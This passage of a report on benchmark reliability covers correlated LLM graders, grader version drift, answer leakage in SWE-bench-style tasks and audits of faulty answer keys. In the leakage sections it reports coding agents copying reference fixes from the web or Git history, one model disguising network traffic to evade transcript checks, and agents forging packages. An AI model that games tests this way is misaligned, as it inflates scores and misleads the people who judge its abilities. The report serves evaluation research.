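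9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With this correlation between their errors, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine graders were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader. On a second dataset, the best single grader beat the panel by 6.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

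Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so the accuracy figures may not apply to clearer tasks. The dependence also appeared when the graders chose the better of two chat responses, a task on which they were much more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight graders, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

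### Omni-MATH-2

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 mathematical Olympiad problems. Its creators also trained a grader, Omni-Judge, to compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) revised the problems and then tested the grader. Revising the problems first helps to separate errors in the questions from errors in the grading.

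A mathematician read every problem twice, repaired formatting and searched for missing figures and other information. The revised dataset, Omni-MATH-2, has 647 edited problem statements (14.6%) and 247 problems (5.6%) tagged as unsuitable for comparison with an exact answer. Of the tagged problems, 115 require a proof, 61 involve an image, 54 require an estimate and 25 should be deleted; some have more than one tag. The remaining 4,181 problems form the clean set.

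Five models answered the clean problems, and both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, marked the answers.

| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.29% | 74.93% | −4.36 points |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 82.95% | 77.45% | −5.50 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.93% | 83.43% | −6.50 points |
| GPT-5 | 84.53% | 83.47% | −1.06 points |
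| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.87% | 86.99% | +0.12 points |

Changing the grader moved Gemini 3 Pro from third place to first. The gap between the graders' scores for Gemini grew from 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of problems to 12.0 on the hardest. Applying the same correction to every model and difficulty level would therefore have been wrong.

The two graders could also give similar totals while disagreeing on many answers. GPT-5's two scores differed by only about 1 point, yet the graders disagreed on 338 of its answers, or 8% of the clean set. GPT-5 mini alone passed roughly 190 of these, and Omni-Judge alone passed roughly 150.

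Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements. Fourteen involved faulty problems or reference answers, and in two others neither grader was counted as wrong. Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of the remaining 84, or 96.4%. In most of those cases, it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number.

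The 96.4% is a share of disagreements, not Omni-Judge's error rate over all answers. The sample came from only one model's answers and could not include mistakes that both graders made. Such mistakes do occur in the tagged problems. In 28 of the 61 image problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to solve the problem, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Both graders also rejected many good estimates because they required an exact match instead of using the contest's scoring rule.

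Faulty reference answers can make a better grader look worse. One problem's reference answer listed four pairs of numbers, but GPT-5 correctly found an infinite family. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to trust the reference and marked GPT-5's answer wrong, while Omni-Judge accepted it for a mistaken reason. Ballon and colleagues did not systematically check the reference answers, so other reference answers are probably wrong too.

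### New grader versions and new kinds of answers

Updating a grader can change its error rates. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a pipeline that scores proposals and selects the top 30%. Replacing Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 changed 59% of the selection, and the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay grading, and all five changed how severely the grader scored. The direction and size of the change varied even within one model family, so a team can't assume the next version will be stricter.

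A team can detect such changes by regularly having the current grader re-mark a fixed set of human-labeled answers, called anchors. The answers and labels stay the same, so a lasting change in the gap between the grader's marks and the labels must come from the grader. *Who Drifted* tests for such a change with a running product that starts at 1. Each new anchor mark multiplies the product by a factor that averages 1 while the grader is unchanged. If the grader never changes, the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

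The method detected the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product under test. When the grader received a stricter prompt, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. A repeated 5% significance test on the same anchors raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. A Page-Hinkley (CUSUM) detector controlled its false alarm rate but detected the switch to the newer Gemini only 8% of the time.

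Anchors do not show how a grader handles answers unlike those in the anchor set. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can lose agreement with people when users' behaviour, the application's policies or the mix of cases changes. Better models can cause the same problem if they begin to give correct answers in forms that the grader doesn't recognise. To detect this loss of agreement, people must label a random sample of recent answers.

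No fixed interval for renewing labels suits every pipeline, because the need depends on what has changed:

- After a change to the grader or its prompt, the team can have the new grader mark the existing labelled answers again. People need not relabel them if the answers still represent current work.
- For a new model under test, PPI needs human labels on that model's own answers. The sensitivity and specificity correction can reuse old labels only if the grader's error rates are the same for the new model, and checking this also takes some new labels.
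- When the tasks, the users or the rules for a correct answer change, people need to label a new sample. If the rules have changed, the old labels may be wrong too.

Gradual changes may have no obvious trigger, so a team also needs to keep labeling a sample of recent answers. Detecting a fall in specificity from 0.80 to 0.70 with 80% power takes about 290 wrong answers from before the change and 290 from after it. If 40% of a model's answers are wrong, the team would have to label about 725 randomly chosen answers in each period. At 50 labels a week, the second sample would take more than three months to collect.

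## Reruns that test for leaked answers

Benchmark answers leak when a model sees them in training or can look them up during the test. Coding benchmarks are especially vulnerable. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, come from changes developers already made to open-source software. The model gets the code from before the change and has to make it pass hidden tests. The developers' own change, which serves as the reference solution, is usually still public on the code-sharing website GitHub.

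Suppose a model can solve a share p of the tasks unaided, has leaked answers to a share f, and always passes when it has the answer. If easy and hard tasks leak equally often, then

score = p + f × (1 − p)

Leaked answers never lower a score, and repeating the test doesn't shrink the boost they give. A model that solves 70% of tasks and uses no leaks scores 70%. One that solves 65% but has leaked answers to 40% of the tasks scores 79%, so the weaker model will usually rank first however many times we test them.

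If the leak is there on the model's first run, the inflated score becomes the baseline and no jump appears. A jump does appear when someone is already tracking the scores before the model starts using the leak. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose SWE-Bench Pro score jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. Other benchmarks showed no similar jump, which made the company suspicious. In a training run described in *Arctic-SWE* (2026), the share of attempts that searched a project's history for later versions rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. Anyone who first tested that model after training would have seen only a high, steady score.

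Leaks through training and leaks during the test need different checks. A model carries an answer learned in training into every test. Whether it can look up an answer during the test depends on the test environment, so the same model can get an inflated score in one laboratory and a sound one in another. Models can also find answers in unexpected places. In an early version of the documentation benchmark *DoGBench* (2026), 31% of runs retrieved the original change from the web, and another 6% copied from other agents' earlier work because the agents shared a machine.

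### Closing the network and the project history

Evaluators can measure the effect of retrieval by running the same tasks with and without access to the answers. Blocking the internet is not enough to remove that access, because a task's files may contain the project's later history in Git, a tool programmers use to track changes, including the fix.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes a strict harness that removes the Git history until scoring and blocks all internet access except to a list of sites that distribute software packages. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, compared this harness with the standard one on SWE-Bench Pro and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. Scores dropped by up to 20.7 points under the strict harness.

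| Benchmark | Model and effort | Standard harness | Strict harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8, max | 87.1% | 73.0% | −14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | −20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.16% | 82.03% | −9.13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7, max | 84.80% | 80.47% | −4.33 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | −7.55 |
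| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80% | 74.40% | −3.40 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.33% | 76.06% | −0.27 |

Chance cannot explain a 14-point drop on Pro's 731 tasks, because the standard error of the difference would be only about 2 points even if the two runs used different questions. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on Pro as well.

The rankings also changed when Cursor compared 18 combinations of model and effort on Multilingual. In the strict harness, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from ninth place to last, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from fifteenth to eighth. Retrieval also exaggerated progress. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, both at maximum effort, the score rose by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 in the strict one. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months,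 and retrieval may explain some of that rise.

Smaller reruns also suggest that leaked answers raise scores. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) removed only the later Git history and compared eight models on 300 Multilingual tasks. None scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0, and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0, which is only six tasks and could be noise. *GameLogicBench* (2026) compared five configurations with the network open and closed. The four that retrieved the original source code all scored higher with the network open.

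### Searching transcripts

A transcript records an agent's commands and their results, so it can reveal whether the agent retrieved the answer. Cursor had a model examine 731 of Opus 4.8's transcripts from SWE-Bench Pro without showing it which attempts had passed. The model found that Opus had copied the fix from the web in 57% of the transcripts and from the Git history in 9%. Among successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

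The share of successes that used a retrieved fix overstates how much retrieval inflated the score. If that share was 63% and the pass rate was 87.1%, about 55% of all tasks passed with a retrieved fix. But closing the retrieval routes lowered the score by only 14.1 points, so Opus could probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a revision of the benchmark. One model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed, and it passed only 237 of them again with GitHub blocked. Some of the 114 losses may be chance, since rerunning only the tasks that a model passed can lower their pass rate but never raise it. Rerunning them with the network still open would show how many passes are lost without the block.

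Repeating the same tasks is more reliable than comparing runs that used retrieval with runs that did not. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that 312 of 439 attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix. Among scored attempts, 96% of those that retrieved the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The two groups may contain different tasks, so the 25-point gap is not a reliable estimate of how much retrieval raised the pass rate.

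Claude models fetched the fix in 4 of 445 attempts in that study, far less often than Opus 4.8 did at Cursor. Retrieval rates therefore don't transfer well between model versions and setups. Jain notes that the model tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told it to work without stopping.

A transcript search can detect retrieval only if the retrieval leaves a recognisable trace. Dan and colleagues found that Gemini had disguised a request to a package site as traffic to the model's own server, which a simple search for web addresses could miss. A visit to GitHub doesn't prove that an agent found the answer, so someone has to check what the site returned. If the model learned the fix in training, its commands may show no sign of it.

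### Help that disappears with the answers

Closing the network can also remove legitimate help, such as documentation and software packages. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) accepts this drawback, even though some task descriptions link to pages or images that the agent then cannot open. It also bans two common Git commands and, where the harness could not block them, counts any successful run that used them as a failure. This could penalise an agent that used them only to understand the code.

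Evaluators make different compromises between blocking leaked answers and letting agents install what they need. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* hides the Git history and blocks GitHub's main addresses, but warns that stronger models may find other routes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* allows no network access and removes any Git history later than the original bug report. Cursor lets agents install packages from approved sites, though such a site might also offer a later release that contains the fix. Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the model. Some agents that could not download a package forged one, and their solutions passed until the team graded them in a clean copy of the environment.

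One way to estimate the lost help is to run the same comparison on tasks from private projects, whose fixes were never online. If closing the network lowered scores by 14 points on public tasks and by 3 on private ones, about 11 points would be a better estimate of the leak. This assumes that legitimate help matters equally for both sets. Jain prefers using only private projects because agents can then keep their normal tools. Cursor has its own benchmark built from private projects, so it stands to gain from this argument, but its rerun also showed that its own model's score was inflated.

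### Asking for the reference solution

Closing off the network does not remove what a model learned in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) tested for such knowledge by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task. GPT-5 could see the task description, the reference solution and the tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw out details. One model judged how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

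All three models reproduced parts of some fixes or task descriptions:

- GPT-5.2 received a task number and part of a sentence about a missing username. It reproduced the exact change to the code, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that a fix had changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number and reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the line number.

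The password check is better evidence than the rest of GPT-5.2's answer, because a good programmer might have guessed the username part from the hint. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter name that the description never gave, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced it. Passing such a task suggests that the model used information that was not in the question.

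OpenAI published examples of memorisation but no count of affected tasks and no corrected scores. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because of memorisation and partly because of broken tests. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation and no complete fix reproduced word for word. Pro still had the retrieval problem that Cursor measured, so a benchmark that shows less memorisation can still leak answers through retrieval.

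*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common recall is. Human experts revealed each SWE-bench Verified task to the models a little at a time, without showing the code. Every model tested recalled specific details for more than 65% of tasks, and part of the fix or tests for more than 18%. The lower figure is more convincing, because someone who knows a popular project well may be able to name the right file without having seen the fix.

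For multiple-choice tests, evaluators can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to fill it in. The option's exact wording is hard to infer from the rest of the question, so a match suggests that the model has memorized it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports much lower match rates on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks, but suggests that patterns in some of the new questions may still have helped models guess.

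When the training data is public, researchers can search it directly. Prathifkumar et al. (2025) cite a search that found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the training data of StarCoder, an open coding model. Outsiders cannot do this for most leading models.

A model that can recall the source of a test task may not have used that memory during the test. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark based on research papers about optimisation, found signs that Claude Fable 5 remembered 103 of them, or 57.2%. When every task that any model seemed to remember was excluded, some models in the middle of the ranking changed places, but the leaders did not. *FrontierOR* also warns that a model may have seen a source paper even if it fails the recall test.

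### Rewording and renaming

Another test is to reword the questions and see whether scores fall. It assumes that the new wording is no harder and that memory depends on the old wording. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) show that the second assumption can fail badly. They trained four models, with four random seeds each, on the exact wording of 100 school mathematics questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen, relative to questions that had not leaked. An audit that compared the two wordings would have found a gap of only about 6 points and missed roughly three-quarters of the effect.

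The paraphrases kept the same numbers, so a memorised answer was still correct. Changing the numbers would make a memorised answer wrong, but a memorised method would still work, and the new numbers could make the arithmetic harder.

For coding tasks, Chen and colleagues renamed files and functions, reordered code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did, and reworded the task descriptions. On SWE-bench Verified, all the changes together lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT-5.1's from 44.6% to 36.2% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell from 56.7% to 42.3%, but it was tested on only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its drop is not directly comparable. Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, compared with at most 2 points for rewording the descriptions alone.

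To check whether the changes simply made the tasks harder, GPT-5.4-mini was also tested on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) with the changes and 19 without. A drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only about four or five tasks, so this check could easily have missed some added difficulty. The number of actions the model took is more informative. The changes increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks.

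Even so, the lower scores may not come entirely from leaked answers, because renaming makes ordinary knowledge of the software less useful, along with any memory of the solution. A programmer who knows Django, a popular web framework, would also work more slowly if someone renamed all its parts. In one Django task, an agent submitted the same fix after the changes but needed 217 actions instead of 37.

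### New questions and their difficulty

A model cannot have learned an answer that did not exist when its training data was collected. Evaluators can therefore compare its scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, or write new questions that resemble those in the old benchmark. Opoku and Banahene describe GSM1k, a set of new questions resembling the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Some model families scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others scored about the same.

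Either comparison assumes that the old and new questions are equally difficult. Without that assumption,

old score − new score = effect of leakage + effect of difficulty

An 8-point drop on new questions could mean that the old answers had leaked or that the new questions are harder. In Scale AI's paper *SWE-Bench Pro*, every model scored lower on the new benchmark than on SWE-bench Verified. That doesn't show that Verified's answers had leaked, because Scale AI designed Pro to be harder, with solutions averaging 107.4 lines of code across 4.1 files.

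Opoku and Banahene measure the difficulty gap with private questions. For each question, they write an original and two rewrites. None of these has ever been public, so leakage cannot explain any gap between them. On 40 private science questions, two models scored 8.8 points higher on the originals than on the rewrites, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. An auditor who saw that gap on a public benchmark could easily have reported a leak. Opoku and Banahene also cite a study in which models with no known exposure scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning.

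The correction subtracts the private gap from the public one and allows for uncertainty in both. Suppose the public gap is 8 points, with an interval from 5 to 11, and the private gap is 5 points, with an interval from 1 to 9. The auditor also allows the difficulty gap to differ by up to 2 points between the two sets. The effect of leakage then lies between

5 − 9 − 2 = −6 and 11 − 1 + 2 = 12 points

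After the correction, the auditor cannot rule out a leakage effect of zero, although the public gap alone looked like clear evidence of leakage. More private questions would narrow the interval but would not reduce the 2-point allowance.

### EVMbench

EVMbench tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. OpenAI released it with the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec in February 2026. The 120 flaws it uses come from 40 public audits, mostly from 2024 and 2025.

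OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed EVMbench in March. The benchmark turns off web access, but OpenZeppelin pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had training data up to May 2025 and GPT-5.2 up to August 2025, so the models had probably seen many of the audit reports. The dates show only that leakage was possible, since OpenZeppelin did not rerun the benchmark or measure any change in scores. EVMbench also includes a marker text that lets developers filter it out of training data, but the marker does not filter out the reports that were already public.

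OpenZeppelin then examined audits from after August 2025, where memorisation was least likely, and found at least four entries listed as serious flaws that cannot be exploited. One supposedly lets a trader cancel an order twice and collect two refunds, but the contract blocks the second cancellation. Such errors could distort a comparison of old and new tasks, because if the newer tasks have more wrong entries in the answer key, models will score lower on them even if nothing has leaked.

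*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on 22 real attacks that took place after every model's release. In EVMbench's original results, the best agent exploited 72.2% of a selected set of flaws. On the new attacks, all 110 attempts by five agents failed. But the new tasks were also stricter, because agents had to read the state of a copied blockchain, prepare the tokens and make a profit without hints.

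In finding flaws, by contrast, the best agent did better on the new set, where it found 65% of the flaws, compared with 47.5% of the original ones in Peng and colleagues' own rerun. Leakage alone would have made the original flaws easier to find, so the two sets must also differ in difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools fell from second place on the original set to last on the new one, but with 22 attacks the standard error of a score is about 10 points, so the drop may be due to chance. The new set is free of leaked answers, but because its difficulty differs, we can't tell from comparing the two sets how much leakage raised the original scores.

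### How much a null result rules out

Opoku and Banahene audited five open models on 200 mathematics and 200 science questions and found no convincing advantage for the public wording. But their rule for declaring a leak was very cautious, and it detected a planted 10-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, explain what determines an audit's power. Let f be the share of questions that the model saw in training. Let e be the average difference between seen and unseen questions on whatever the audit measures, divided by the standard deviation among unseen questions. For a one-sided test at 5% significance and 80% power, the number of questions needed is roughly

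n = (2.49 / (f × e))²

With e = 0.5, an audit needs about 100 questions if the model saw half of them, and about 2,500 if it saw a tenth. At the same e, an audit using all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified could reliably detect a leak only if the model had seen at least 22% of them. The formula assumes a well-matched set of unseen questions for comparison. It was unreliable for small samples in Shihab and colleagues' experiments, so they recommend simulating the actual test before relying on it. If a leak doesn't affect what the audit measures, e is zero and the audit can't detect the leak, however many questions it uses.

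## Audits of answer keys, tests and task descriptions

Reviewers can't detect a wrong answer key from past scores, so they have to examine the questions. Developers had been comparing models on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and SWE-Bench Pro for months before audits published in 2026 found faults in 42% of FrontierMath's problems and roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks.

An audit usually has five steps:

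1. Choose the items most likely to be faulty, since experts can rarely check a whole benchmark.
2. Examine each item's description, answer key and tests, along with models' attempts at it.
3. Have people with the right expertise decide whether there is a fault.
4. Correct the item, or remove it if no correction is possible.
5. Score the models again.

Auditors need to see models' attempts because some faults don't show in the question or the answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a school mathematics question that was clear and had the correct answer, 7 dollars, in its key. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

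### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath originally had 350 problems. Tiers 1–3 had 300, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 had 50 research-level problems. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets a point only if the answer matches the key.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them all before any scores changed. The corrected benchmark came out on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these totals:

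| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

The 147 changed problems are 42% of the original set, more than the one-third flagged in May, so the first pass either missed some errors or counted only the worst ones. Earlier human reviews had caught far fewer errors, putting the rate near 1 in 20, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy.

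Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Scores would rise if most of the errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. If all of the errors had done so, a perfect solver could have scored at most 62% on the original Tier 4. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version.

It is less certain how much the corrections alone raised scores. Digital Applied compares a Tier 4 score of about 35.4% for GPT-5.5 in April with 72.5% in June, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. A score of 35.4% is about 18 of the original 50 problems. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 faulty problems before the audit and then solved all 12 that Epoch AI corrected, it would have solved 30 of the remaining 43, or about 70%. The reported rise is slightly larger than even this best case, so chance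 or different settings probably contributed. Digital Applied warns that the two scores come from different dates and that the newer one has a wide margin of error. It also lists a Google system that rose from 48% to about 75.6%, but the first run had no limit on computing power, unlike other models' runs.

A cleaner comparison would run one model with the same settings on both versions and report its scores on the 203 unchanged problems separately. If those scores were the same, the rest of the rise would come from the changed problems. Only Epoch AI and those it gives access could do this for the full set, because just twelve problems are public.

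### Coding tasks

For coding benchmarks, auditors also have to check whether the tests reject correct solutions that differ from the reference solution.

To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. To investigate, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

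They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests require code details that the description does not specify. One such task is to add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws software diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses a different function name fails immediately. In another 26, the tests check for features that the description does not request. One set of tests covers three separate bugs in a mathematical function, although the description mentions only one. The other seven tasks have miscellaneous faults.

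The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, and the audit did not recheck the benchmark's other 362 tasks. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A perfect programmer who could not guess the missing requirements would therefore score at most about 84%, not far above the best model's 80.9%. Much of the apparent slowdown could have come from the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks separately.

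In one review, AI agents could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a truly missing requirement from one that a programmer could infer from the project's conventions. The agents made several independent passes, then a researcher read their summaries and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five software engineers formed their own view of each task before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

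Both reviews sorted the faults into four kinds:

| Fault | Example of the effect | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | A correct solution fails because it names a function differently | Lowers them |
| Underspecified description | A solution fails because it lacks a feature that no one requested | Lowers them |
| Misleading description | A solution fails because it follows the instructions | Lowers them |
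| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete solution passes | Raises them |

The two groups differed most on low-coverage tests. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks (about 69), and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1% (about 30). The agents may therefore be better at noticing tests that fail correct solutions than tests that pass incomplete ones.

Models can still pass some tasks classed as "broken". If the three faults that lower scores made tasks impossible, the highest possible score would be about 76%, whichever review one uses. The best reported score was 80.3%, so at least one model must have passed tasks with those faults. A model can guess an unstated detail correctly or get it from a leaked solution, so strict tests increase the advantage that leaked answers give.

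OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

### Agreement among models

An answer key may be wrong when many good models agree on a different answer. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this idea on MMLU in a preprint of 1 December 2026. Twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, answered 5,406 questions. On 69 of them, all twelve chose the same answer, and it differed from the key.

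The researchers reached a verdict on 63 of the 69 and found the key wrong in all 63. The models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option for the other. One of the faulty questions asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase adds as much to spending as it takes from net exports.

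Correcting these keys gives each of the twelve models 61 more correct answers, or 1.1 percentage points. The correction can't change their ranking, because the method selects only questions that all twelve answered the same way. A model outside the group might gain less.

Unanimous disagreement with a key is good evidence that the key is wrong, but checking for it misses most wrong keys. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 of the keys in the comparison. The twelve models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of those, so the method missed 51, or 60%. If it catches 40% of all wrong keys, the 63 it found imply a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The total could be higher if the errors experts had already found are easier than average for models to spot.

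When models all disagree with an answer key, how likely the key is to be wrong depends on how often the models make the same mistake. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, 300 of which have wrong keys, and the models unanimously dispute 120 of those wrong keys. If they also share a mistake on 0.1% of the correctly keyed questions, they dispute about 10 correct keys, and 92% of the disputed keys are wrong. If they share a mistake on 5%, they dispute 485 correct keys, and only 20% of the disputed keys are wrong.

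Shared mistakes seem to be common on difficult medical questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers per question. When all eight agreed, the answer was wrong 13.4% of the time on MedQA, a benchmark of medical board exam questions, and 79.0% of the time on the much harder MedXpertQA. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the key, so some of these cases may be errors in the key. But on MedXpertQA these cases make up about 23% of all questions, and the key would have to be extraordinarily bad to account for most of them.

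Instructing the models to argue against the consensus changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing them retrieved documents with evidence against their answer changed 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers, depending on the benchmark, and 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. An auditor could use the second method to decide which disputes to send to experts first, though it left most of the wrong answers unchanged.

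*From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on medical questions and shows how disputes over answer keys can turn out when the models' agreement is weaker. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the keys without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer then tried to defend each key that Opus flagged. On 94 questions, no model matched the key and at least eight agreed on another answer. The flag survived the second review on 59 of these, but the reviewer's own answer matched the models' answer on only 45.

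Few medical keys are simply wrong. Among the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, 60 flags remained: 39 for ambiguous or flawed questions, 15 for an equally defensible alternative answer, 4 for wrong keys and 2 for outdated ones. A new key would fix only the last six. The other questions need rewriting, a second accepted answer or removal.

Repeated questions allow a check of answer keys that doesn't depend on models. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) uses official Taiwanese exams, which often reuse questions. It compared the official keys within 31,312 groups of duplicates and found 27 apparent conflicts, only two of which were real. Fourteen of the others depended on pictures missing from the text, and nine came from differences in spacing or punctuation. Comparing answer letters instead of answer texts would have produced far more false conflicts, because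 exams reorder the options. On another dataset, that mistake had produced 322 apparent conflicts, of which one was real. The method takes little work, but it can't find a wrong answer that the examiners copied along with the question.

### Statistical flags

Truong and colleagues use the pattern of right and wrong marks to look for faults in a benchmark. If a benchmark measures one ability, stronger models should do better than weaker ones on each question. When weaker models do better, something may be wrong with the question, its answer key or the grader.

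One measure is the item–total correlation, the correlation between models' marks on a question and their scores on the whole benchmark. Suppose six models score 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40. On a two-option question, the models that scored 60 and 40 choose the wrong answer and the others choose the right one. With a correct key, the correlation is +0.62. If the key is wrong, every mark reverses and the correlation becomes −0.62.

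The other two measures compare a question with every other question. The first averages the question's tetrachoric correlations with the others, which estimate how strongly the abilities behind two right-or-wrong marks are related. The second adds up the question's covariances with the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce. Truong and colleagues prove that none of the three measures should be negative if the total score captures everything relevant about a model's ability.

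Truong and colleagues tested the measures on 997 questions from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. An earlier revision had found 88 of these invalid. The measures found invalid questions sooner than two simpler methods did, but each measure missed some. Flagging a question when any of the three measures looks suspicious eventually finds more errors, while requiring all three to agree wastes less of the reviewers' time at first.

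Experts then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest share of confirmed faults, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. The checks also found 16 invalid GSM8K questions that the earlier revision, though careful, had missed.

The flags were more precise when the analysis included more models from more organisations. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, which is easier for a public leaderboard than for a team with three models of its own. A good question can also have a negative correlation if the benchmark measures several skills. For example, a question about Thai grammar may favour a model that is weak at everything else.

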